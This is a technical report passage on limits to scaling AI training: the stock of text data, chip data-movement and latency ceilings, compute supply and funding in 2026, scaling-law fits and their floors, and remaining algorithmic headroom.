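*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The revised version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), puts the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

The revised estimate starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the group reached a median estimate of 510 trillion. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on, and training on it repeatedly can have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. This gives an effective stock for 2028 of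 about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the formula above.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the date moved. The 2022 estimate assumed that about half of all good training text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which added another factor of two to five. Together, these findings raised the estimate 10- to 25-fold. Data sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so the larger stock should last roughly three to four years longer, close to the change Villalobos and colleagues made. The original forecast was wrong about which text was usable, as the lithography forecasts were wrong about lenses.

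The date when the text runs out also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Many train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If developers use five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues expect the text to run out a year earlier, when training runs reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

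The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all that compute had gone into training under the Chinchilla rule, Grok 4 would have needed about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock of text. Text was therefore probably not yet a hard limit for models of that size, though good text on particular subjects may be much scarcer.

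Developers have several ways around a shortage, which is why the 2030 study's range for data is so wide. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, together they would add about 400 trillion tokens. But published estimates range from 2 to 290 tokens per image, and few researchers have tested how much images improve a model's use of language. Private messages and closed social media could add about two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues thought that privacy law and the division of this data among rival companies would keep developers from using most of it. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

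Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, could relax the limit much further. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. In other subjects the evidence was mixed when both studies appeared, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can become less varied and less realistic. Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough data would roughly double the compute a run needs. If that is right and compute grows fourfold a year, using synthetic data would delay a run of a given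 size by only about six months.

Developers could still train larger models without new text. Epoch AI calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### Moving data between chips

Adding chips does not always make a run faster. To spread the work, a developer cuts each matrix multiplication into smaller blocks. Halving every side of a cube-shaped block reduces a chip's arithmetic to an eighth, but reduces the data it must exchange only to a quarter. If the blocks become small enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

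Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated when moving data begins to limit training runs. They wrote a simulator that tries every way of dividing a three-month run among a cluster's chips and picks the fastest. With H100s and 2024 networks, the cluster's efficiency falls below 80% of a single chip's at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, but its connections between servers are only twice as fast, so it runs short of data sooner.

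Beyond this point, a developer can still train larger models, but at a higher price. In the simplest case, efficiency falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips would do about five times the work.

Latency sets a firmer limit. A model must finish one batch before it starts the next, and within a batch it must finish one layer before it starts the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs four multiplications in sequence, two on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a batch takes at least

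100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such batches fit into three months. At 4 million tokens each, they total 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters under the Chinchilla rule. The run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips could not make it larger.

Under Amdahl's law, the sequential part of training limits the speedup from adding processors. Gustafson avoided this limit by enlarging the problem while the sequential part stayed the same. A larger language model usually needs more batches and more layers, so its sequential part grows too.

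The ceiling scales with the square of the batch size and inversely with the squares of the number of layers and the delay, so a threefold error in any of them changes it about ninefold. The table gives the run size at which efficiency starts to fall under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Run size (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s and the networks of 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ |
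| The fastest links of 2024 between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 2024 hardware, with batches that grow faster as runs get larger | 3 × 10³³ |

Batch size makes the most difference. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but above a critical batch size, they add little to what the model learns at each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported roughly the cube root, which produces the last row of the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that row rather optimistic and complained that this important question had received little research.

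Epoch AI estimated a similar range for the latency limit in the 2030 study, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. It allowed for runs of up to nine months and much larger batches, but also assumed longer delays between servers. Cost will probably limit training runs before latency does. At 2024 rental prices for H100s, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### How long a run can last

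A developer with a fixed number of chips can enlarge a run by training for longer, but a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and may overtake the earlier run before it ends. *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, derives a limit on a run's length from this tradeoff.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts s years before it. If the effective compute available to a new run grows at a continuous rate r, the run achieves an amount proportional to

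s × e^(−rs)

The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks the earlier the run starts. The product is largest when s = 1/r, so a run should last no more than 1/r years.

If only chips improve, and their performance per dollar doubles every two years, r is 0.35 and the limit is 2.9 years. Adding the 2.7-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured lowers the limit to about nine months. If budgets also grow 2.5-fold a year, the limit falls to just over five months. This agrees with the 2030 study, in which Epoch AI expected runs to stay below six months unless progress in chips or software slowed.

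Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, and GPT-4 probably took about 100. Runs can therefore become two or three times as long, but developers can use that gain only once. If chips and algorithms improve more slowly, waiting for better ones is less useful and developers can train for longer, which partly offsets the slowdown. The formula leaves out the option of changing the method partway through a run, which would make long runs more attractive.

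### Money and lead times

The 2030 study examined technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster, though Epoch AI estimated its cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) addresses that question.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they used only 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry.

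Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, almost 1% of world output. For the world's computing power to grow fourfold a year while chips deliver 50% more computing per dollar each year, investment has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's world output in 2032. Like Moore's 1995 calculation for the semiconductor industry, this one gives only the latest possible date for a slowdown. Growth will almost certainly slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. That is conceivable, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and a company that could automate much of their work would have reason to invest trillions.

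Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays flat while chips deliver 40% more computing power per dollar each year. If nobody retires old chips, the world's stock grows 84% in the first year, 64% in the second and 55% in the third, and its growth rate gradually approaches 40%. In this report's terms, that is a slowdown, not a plateau. The slowdown could be worse if flat spending also left chip manufacturers with less money for research, since the 40% improvement depends partly on that research.

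Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower compute growth would affect METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. In their model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need compute. Slower compute growth then delays some milestones by years relative to the existing trend. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up algorithmic research enough to make up for scarce compute, so it may exaggerate the delay.

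Larger clusters may also take longer to build. Developers could once rent enough chips in existing buildings, but a site of several gigawatts may need its own power station, and the latest American plants above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. If a developer waits for the results from one cluster before ordering another ten times as large, compute can grow tenfold a year when construction takes one year, but only 3.2-fold when it takes two years and 2.2-fold when it takes three. Developers can order earlier, but they would be committing tens of billions of dollars before they know how well the previous model works.

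### The supply in 2026

Sales of AI computing power have doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. They grew sixfold in 2023, which Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. Extending the 2023 rate for three years would have overestimated sales by a factor of 14. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations.

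The lower rate fits the 2030 study well. The study assumes that production grows 30% to 100% a year and that chips get 44% faster each year, which implies that sales of computing power grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the total passes 100 million in late 2027, so there should be enough chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP well before 2030.

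Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is faster than current sales are growing, because the total started from a small base. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must eventually slow to the same rate. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can sustain the difference only by giving the largest runs a larger share of the world's chips, training for longer or using the chips more efficiently, and each of these has a limit.

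Individual sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 300,000 by June 2025. The site that held the record that month, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later grew to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. These sites are already at the lower end of the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the study expected for a single campus in 2030.

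If this trend continued, one site would have 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2028. Even with chips four times as efficient as the H100, the site would need more than 8 gigawatts. That is more than the study's estimate of the power a single campus could get by 2030, so either the trend will slow or developers will spread their largest runs over several sites.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not the supply of processor dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. The 2030 study had named the same two bottlenecks. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

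Chip production was therefore the binding constraint on the industry in 2025, and probably still is. This is compatible with the study, which ranked power first for 2030. Power has not yet stopped the largest developers from expanding. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Each company would then have about as much power as the study's 2030 run would need, but spread over many sites and uses.

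Today's largest single runs are smaller than physical inputs would allow. At the speed the study assumed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, 40 times as much as Grok 4's training took. Developers do not put all their chips into one run because they also need them to serve customers and run experiments. The study assumed that a company might put 80% of its computing into one run, which now looks too high. A lower share would reduce the forecast in proportion, but if computing grows fourfold a year, halving the share would delay a run of a given size by only about six months.

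Funding is already under pressure. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. Lenders can keep investment growing for some years, but they will want it to produce profits. A loss of confidence could slow construction much faster than a shortage of power or chips would.

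## Scaling-law experiments and the floor in the loss

Supply accounting estimates how large a training run can get, but not how good the resulting model will be. To estimate that, AI researchers train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their pretraining losses, and extrapolate it to larger runs. Most scaling laws include a floor, called the irreducible loss.

The first widely used scaling laws for language models, published in 2020, contradicted each other at roughly three times GPT-3's training compute. The researchers who fitted them suspected that language models would reach their best possible performance around that point. Developers then changed how they divided compute between model size and text, and training runs have since used several hundred times the compute at that point. Estimates of the floor in the loss still differ, and better training methods have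 lowered the floor in experiments with little text. Even if pretraining loss flattened, abilities could keep improving, because a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability.

### From small models to a formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

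L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

The formula shows why many large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. DeepMind's Gopher and the later Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla was a smaller model trained on more data.

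| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their advice on how to divide compute, and it clearly outperformed Gopher. The experiments for one of their methods stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Chinchilla tested an almost 200-fold extrapolation in compute. It was a good test of the advice, but it revealed little about the floor, which lies well below Chinchilla's loss.

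The formula also gives the rate of diminishing returns. Training compute is about 6ND, and the loss is lowest when N grows as compute to the power b/(a + b) and D as compute to the power a/(a + b). With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has 2.8 times the parameters and trains on 3.5 times the tokens. The size penalty shrinks to 2.8^(−0.34) of its old value and the data penalty to 3.5^(−0.28), both about 0.70. About 70% of the reducible loss therefore remains after a tenfold increase in compute, and 49% after a hundredfold increase.

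Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or three years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. In Lu's worked example, which uses a smaller exponent, the same reduction takes 60,000 times the compute. A forecast based on diminishing returns therefore depends heavily on the exponent the forecaster uses.

### A ceiling that depended on the recipe

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had studied smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their formulas included no floor for the loss, although they noted that the loss had to level off eventually. They also found a reason to expect the formulas to fail before then.

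"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that the loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.050. When text was the limit, the loss was proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.095. The paper recommended using most additional compute for larger models, with the number of tokens growing only as compute to the power 0.26. With text growing that slowly, the loss could fall only as compute to the power −0.025 (0.095 × 0.26), half as fast as the compute law predicted. At some point the compute law would therefore predict a lower loss than the available text allowed.

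Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their scaling laws would break down at or before about 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute (about 9 × 10²³ FLOP), 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7. They conjectured that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 an estimate of the irreducible loss.

They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Their published constants, which are rounded, instead put the crossing at about 10⁵ petaflop-days and a loss of 1.5. Because the two curves have such similar slopes, a small error in either slope moves the crossing a long way. Their estimated loss of 1.7 is close to Hoffmann's 1.69, but the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently, so the match is probably a coincidence.

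The recipe was wrong to increase text so slowly. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of 3.2. Hoffmann's group traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all models, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted their estimate of how to balance model size and data.

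If tokens grow as compute to the power 0.5, as in the new recipe, Kaplan's data law allows the loss to fall as compute to the power −0.0475. This is close to the compute law's exponent of −0.050, so the contradiction nearly disappears. The new recipe was a design shift because it removed the assumption that had produced the ceiling.

GPT-4 used about 23 times the compute at the predicted crossing, and Grok 4 nearly 600 times. Models kept improving beyond the crossing, so the conjecture about maximal performance was wrong. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for example, OpenAI reported a lower loss on its own code for a later model than for GPT-4. The more cautious prediction, that the laws would break down by the crossing, is harder to fault, because developers abandoned the recipe that the compute law described.

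### How uncertain the floor is

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked Hoffmann's formula without access to the original data. They recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they estimated E, the floor in the loss, at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of Hoffmann's 1.69.

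In the original fit, Hoffmann's group averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which caused the fitting program to stop before it found the best constants. The paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises Chinchilla's data penalty from 0.14 to 0.16. Its confidence intervals were suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

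The table gives the loss for optimally divided compute under both sets of constants, using Hoffmann's unrounded values.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.80 with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. That is below the refitted formula's floor, the lowest loss it allows at any scale. The two formulas' floors differ by 0.12, and Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.16 above the refitted floor. A forecaster who used either floor as the limit of language modelling could therefore be wrong about most of the remaining room for improvement.

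The advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens is more secure. For a model like Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods, while the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio varies as compute to the power (a − b)/(a + b). The ratio therefore stays constant if the exponents a and b are equal, and in the refit they nearly are.

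The fitting error also affected estimates of how much text large models would need. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, Hoffmann's faulty fit gave an estimate of 1,425 trillion tokens, while another of the group's methods gave 292 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of text at about 400 trillion tokens, which would cover the smaller amount but not the larger.

Better fitting does not remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the standard formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest run. Reaching the same loss required 14 to 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic fit as under the most optimistic one, depending on the data set. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year,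 that difference moves the date of reaching a given loss by 1.8 to 3.3 years.

Part of this spread came from imperfect fitting, since the usual method left the fitting error 2% to 180% above its minimum. But on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the minimum differed 75-fold in their predictions of the compute required. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits. Even those predictions depend on the formula remaining valid at larger scales.

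### Breaks beyond the data

On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allowed the line to bend. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the quantity being scaled, and a is the floor. The break occurs at x = d, where the slope changes by c₁. A small f makes the break sharp. Each additional break adds another factor of the same form.

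Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on larger training runs that they had left out of the fit. It gave the best extrapolation for 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best formula. Much of its advantage comes from describing curves that older formulas cannot, including those where the error rises before it falls.

However, the formula can't predict a sharp break from data well before it. Suppose f is 0.1 and c₁ is 1. Halfway to the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the last factor is 0.9999, so the break has changed the reducible part of y by only 0.01%, too little to measure. At ten times the break point, the same factor is 0.1. A break that flattens the curve is just as hard to predict as one that steepens it.

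Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data up to about 415. A successor, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), accurately extrapolates a network's performance on a task where it shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The paper also examines the limits of such predictions.

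Gentle bends are easier to detect. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results, since straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different predictions, but they left it out of their main analysis. A smooth scaling law is therefore reasonable evidence about the next few multiples of compute but weak evidence either way about the next thousandfold increase.

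### Training when text is scarce

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what happens when developers have to repeat text. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (passes through the text). To describe the results, they replaced the number of tokens with an effective number:

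effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

| Epochs | Value compared with one pass through the text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Beyond about 16 epochs, the returns faded quickly. They also found that mixing in code could double the effective amount of text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

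The ceiling of 16 comes from the shape of the formula, which assumes that extra repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, repetition made some runs worse. With 44 epochs, for instance, the loss rose midway through training because the model overfitted, memorising its text instead of learning general patterns. Muennighoff and colleagues left overfitting out of their formula but expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) could prevent it.

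Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried this with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. Under standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then greatly increased weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's parameters towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and larger models now kept improving. With N in billions of parameters, the losses followed

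L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

By this formula, no model trained this way could reach a loss below 3.43, however large. Kim and colleagues then trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43. The estimated floor for an unlimited number of models was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when the group chose settings that suited ensembles. Making the individual models larger as well lowered it further. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match this last result.

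The floor of 3.43 was therefore a limit of one training method, even though the amount of text was fixed. If the same gain held for the whole stock of human text, it would delay a shortage by about two years, because the text required under the Chinchilla rule roughly doubles each year when compute grows 4.5-fold a year. That is a large extrapolation, since the stock is about two million times larger than Kim's data set. The group fitted the three constants in the formula that gave 3.43 to only four model sizes, although repeating the runs changed the estimated floors by no more than 0.02.

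The scaling law also changes form when text is scarce. Hoffmann's formula has separate penalties for size and data, so having less text should raise a small model's loss as much as a large one's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it raised the loss of large models more. They proposed a formula that links the two penalties, and it predicted held-out results better than Hoffmann's. They also trained models on both normal text and text with some tokens hidden, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

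Xu and colleagues also corrected an earlier finding that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, make better use of scarce text than ordinary models. They reproduced the finding with standard weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing poorly tuned models.

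Developers may run out of one kind of text long before they run out of text in general. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the work on repetition to this case. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers one law for cases where compute, data or model size is the binding constraint. A developer who reaches the data limit can still improve the model by other means, as long as those keep working.

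### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the kinds of attempts that succeed. Researchers usually measure the result as a pass rate, the share of problems solved. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, which can be written as

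pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. If the rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1, the model reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times that compute. The next tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points.

A curve of this kind always has a ceiling, so fitting one does not show that the ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both matched the data used for fitting well, but which one better matched later measurements varied by training run and test. The paper therefore does not treat the fitted values of A as long-run ceilings, and it warns that C_mid is not the point where saturation begins.

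The straight line cannot continue forever either, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one training run gained 9.52 percentage points for each unit of log compute. At that rate, a score would go from 0 to 100% in less than eleven units.

Compute spent on running a trained model (inference) has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a computer can check the answers. With 100 independent attempts it succeeds 63% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always succeeds. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the model succeeds only 0.1% of the time even with 1,000 attempts. A test that mixes problems of such different difficulty can show slow, steady gains over a very wide range of compute. Without a checker, the developer might choose the most common answer, and extra attempts stop helping once it is clear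 which answer that is, even if it is wrong.

Kim's ensembles are a measured example of gains from inference compute, because every model in the ensemble has to run for each prediction. The loss above the floor fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, so the curve saturates, with each doubling of inference compute halving the remaining gain. But when the group trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the inference compute. Developers can use this method to turn gains from inference into a better model, then run that model with more inference compute.

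### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Kaplan and colleagues used a thought experiment to explain why the size of a change in loss can mislead. No model can predict random tokens, so adding them to the training text would raise every model's average loss without changing how well it predicts the real text. With one random token after each real one and their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an improvement from 1.90 to 1.80 on the real text becomes one from 6.36 to 6.31 averaged over all tokens, so a fall of 5% looks like one of less than 1%. The distance to the floor is therefore more informative than the total loss, but researchers do not know the floor well enough to measure that distance accurately.

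Averaging can also hide important improvements. Suppose one token in a hundred, such as the choice of method in a proof, determines whether a solution is correct. If the model's probability for the right token rises from 10% to 90% at those points and stays the same elsewhere, the average loss falls by only 0.022. Small gains also build up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it does so 90% of the time.

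Real models show the same effect. Hoffmann's formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.06 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as Chinchilla's better training algorithm. In Xu's experiments, hiding tokens lowered the largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 10.2 points.

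A lower loss does not guarantee such gains. Xu's largest model improved on only six of eight test measures, and its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose by just 2.2 points.

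## How much room algorithms have left

Developers can also lower a model's loss without more compute by finding a better training algorithm. If a shortage of power, chips or money stopped training runs from growing, models could keep improving this way until researchers could find no better algorithms.

For many textbook problems, such as sorting a list, researchers have proved a limit on how fast any algorithm can be, and the best algorithms reach it for about two-thirds of these problems. Nobody has proved such a limit for training a language model, and estimates of the remaining room rest largely on guesses. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell almost threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, but much of that reduction probably occurs only in large training runs, so progress may slow if runs stop growing.

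### Problems with a proved limit

In complexity theory, a lower bound is a number of steps that every algorithm for a problem needs at least, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. Sorting is the standard example. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison of two items has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and sorting by comparisons needs at least log₂(n!) of them. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons. Mergesort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, needs at most 19 million, so no other method that compares pairs of items can beat it by more than about 3%.

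Unlike Wall's estimate of five instructions per cycle, this ceiling covers techniques that nobody has thought of. But it applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items. Counting sort, a method for whole numbers in a limited range, instead uses each number as a position in a table and needs only about four steps per item.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected 113 problems from 57 textbooks and traced the history of the algorithms for each. They considered only exact algorithms and measured how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Just under half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, while algorithms for 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The table compares the gains with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

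| Problem size n | Problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

A better algorithm often brings larger gains on larger problems because it changes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For example, early methods for finding the item nearest to a given one checked all n items, while later ones need only about log₂(n) steps. This reduces the number of steps about 15-fold for 100 items and nearly 4-million-fold for 100 million.

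Progress on these problems has slowed. Researchers improved the algorithms for about a third of the known problems in the 1970s but for only 7% in the 2010s. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked up the proved limits for the same 113 problems and found that algorithms had already reached them for 64% of the problems and were close for another 15%. Much of the slowdown may therefore be a real plateau, which is rare among the cases in this history.

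However, an algorithm that is "optimal" in this sense might still become ten times faster, because the bounds ignore constant factors. About 15% of the bounds also depend on unproved conjectures. Liu counts some very slow algorithms as optimal because theorists believe that no fast exact method exists, but users can often do much better on the cases they meet in practice. One example is mixed-integer programming, a planning method used for tasks such as scheduling. A study that Ho and colleagues cite found that better algorithms alone made mixed-integer programming software about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020.

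For matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, the only bound Liu lists is the time needed to read the input. Two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices contain 2 × 10⁸ numbers, while the standard method performs 10¹² multiplications, so the bound leaves room for a 5,000-fold saving. Theorists have found methods that come much closer to the bound, but their constant factors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation.

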